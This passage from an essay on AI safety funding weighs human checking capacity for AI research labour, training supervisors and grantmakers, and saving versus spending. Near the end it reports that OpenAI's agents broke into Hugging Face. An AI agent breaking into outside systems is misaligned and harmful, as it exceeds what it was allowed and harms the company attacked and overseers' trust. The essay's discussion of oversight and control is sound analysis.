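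| AI hours per hour of checking | Cost of one checked AI hour | Checkers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $154 | 65,000 |
| 10 | $19 | 53,000 |
| 100 | $5.50 | 18,000 |
| 1,000 | $4.15 | 2,400 |
| 10,000 | $4.02 | 250 |

Even if all of the roughly 1,100 people in McAleese's count became checkers, each hour of checking would have to cover more than 2,200 AI hours for them to oversee $10 billion of AI labour in a year. If AI hours cost ten times as much, each hour of checking would have to cover only about 220 AI hours, but the money would buy about a tenth as much work.

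Nobody has published a good estimate of the ratio of agent-hours to hours of human checking. If OpenAI's researchers spent a tenth of their time checking, 3.1 agent-hours for each human hour would mean about 31 agent-hours for each hour of checking. The ratio would be much higher for work that a benchmark can score, and perhaps below one for an argument that takes an expert a week to follow.

OpenAI's spending suggests another limit. Its median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using over $600 of inference a day at public prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The researcher at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000 a day, or $1.75 million a year. The 1,100 people in McAleese's count would spend about $165 million a year if they all used as much as the median researcher, and about $1.9 billion if they all used as much as the one at the 90th percentile. Both totals could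 grow quickly, since the median researcher had used agents only modestly in January. Still, they support Stein-Perlman's doubt that today's organisations could spend $10 billion on AI labour well.

### Whom should the field train?

One response is to train fewer junior researchers. At $150,000 a year for 2,000 hours of work, a junior costs $75 an hour, almost 19 times as much as an AI researcher in the August experiment. If the junior would mainly write code and run experiments that someone else designed, an agent may soon be better value. Mentors would also get back the time they now spend teaching.

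People who check AI research start out as juniors, and someone who begins in early 2027 will probably need until at least 2030 to become a research lead. Turning that person away does little harm if AI takes over research in 2028, but if that takes until 2033, the field will have fewer people who can tell good research from bad. Programmes could keep their places and change the training, for example by having juniors look for errors that a mentor has planted in AI-written papers.

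The case for training more supervisors is stronger. If each hour of checking supports 100 hours of AI work, an extra supervisor who checks for 1,000 hours a year makes another 100,000 AI hours usable. Even if an AI hour is worth only a tenth of a human research hour, that equals 10,000 human hours, or five researcher-years, every year. This resembles the multiplier argument for recruiting, except that the extra workers are AI systems. The argument fails if AI becomes good enough to check its own research, and it is weak if checking takes almost as long as doing the work.

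Experienced people from other fields could fill some of these jobs sooner than beginners could, and existing researchers could spend less time on their own experiments. Neither change would fully solve the problem, because someone who writes excellent code may still not know which safety questions matter.

A third group would build the organisations that spend the money. Cotra thinks funders and their grantees should keep testing how much of their own work AI can do, and move towards research that is easy to automate if it proves useful. For instance, if AI becomes especially good at mathematics, a funder might support more mathematical safety research. Her former employer already pays for AI subscriptions and computing credits for many grantees. She suggests tracking that spending separately from other grants, so the funder can see whether it is growing as fast as AI is improving.

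The funder may be slow to act on what it learns. Cotra described a process in which a junior grantmaker proposes a grant and two to four levels of staff pass it upwards. That can work for a normal grant, but nobody would want a junior employee to start a $1 billion purchase of AI labour. Senior staff might also hesitate for months, because spending $10 billion on a false alarm would leave nothing for the real event.

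*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says Coefficient Giving is expected to make around $1 billion in AI grants from its main donor's money in 2026. A plan to spend ten times as much would need rules about who can approve it, agreements with AI companies and people who can direct AI agents. The people who arrange all this need time to do it before AI labour becomes useful, so they have to be hired beforehand.

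### Save for the window, or spend on people now?

Saving money for AI labour is a bet that the money can buy useful work in a short period. Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, summarises her view that perhaps a year or less could pass between AI automating AI research and the arrival of uncontrollably powerful systems. If those systems arrived within weeks, donors might not notice the period before it ended.

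The best reason to save is that AI companies may neglect safety work when AI labour becomes available. They say they will use AI to make later systems safe, but none has committed a specific share of its AI labour to this. Cotra imagines a company with the AI equivalent of 100,000 very capable people that puts only 100 of them on safety because its competitors are close behind. Outside money could then add a great deal, if the companies used the results.

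Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that the window lasts long enough to act in. If it does, there is a 60% chance that outsiders can buy good models at today's price, and if they can, a 50% chance that organisations are ready to use them. The chance of all three is 18%. Ignoring investment returns, a saved dollar would have to do about 5.6 times as much good in the window as a dollar spent on people now to match its expected value.

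AI labour could reach that level. If one hour of checking is enough for 100 AI hours, a checked AI hour costs $5.50, so the $75 that pays for an hour of junior research would buy about 14 checked AI hours. If each is half as useful as the junior's hour, a saved dollar does nearly seven times as much good as a dollar spent on junior research, and saving is slightly better. If an hour of checking is enough for only ten AI hours, a saved dollar does about twice as much good, and saving is clearly worse.

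Other donors' savings could also change the result. Stein-Perlman expects that doubling today's giving would halve the value of an extra dollar. If other donors have saved enough to double spending in the window, and the effect is the same then, saving is worse than spending now even at 100 AI hours per hour of checking. The example also counts only the research people do now. Some of them would later be the checkers and managers who make the saved money useful, which strengthens the case for hiring them early.

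Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood shows what early spending can buy. According to TNW, Redwood received $36 million in November 2025. The following July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI wanted outside analysts, Redwood's chief scientist could spend six days at its offices working with two METR researchers. A donor who still had $36 million that July could not have produced someone with his experience in time. The same would be true of anyone else a donor needed at short notice during the window, though one successful case doesn't show that most early grants are this useful.

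Donors will probably save much of their money anyway, because they have far more than AI safety groups can spend soon. Spending a few hundred million dollars more on supervisors, founders and grantmakers would reduce even a $40 billion reserve by only about 1%. That money is easier to spare than the time of the experienced researchers who would have to train these people.
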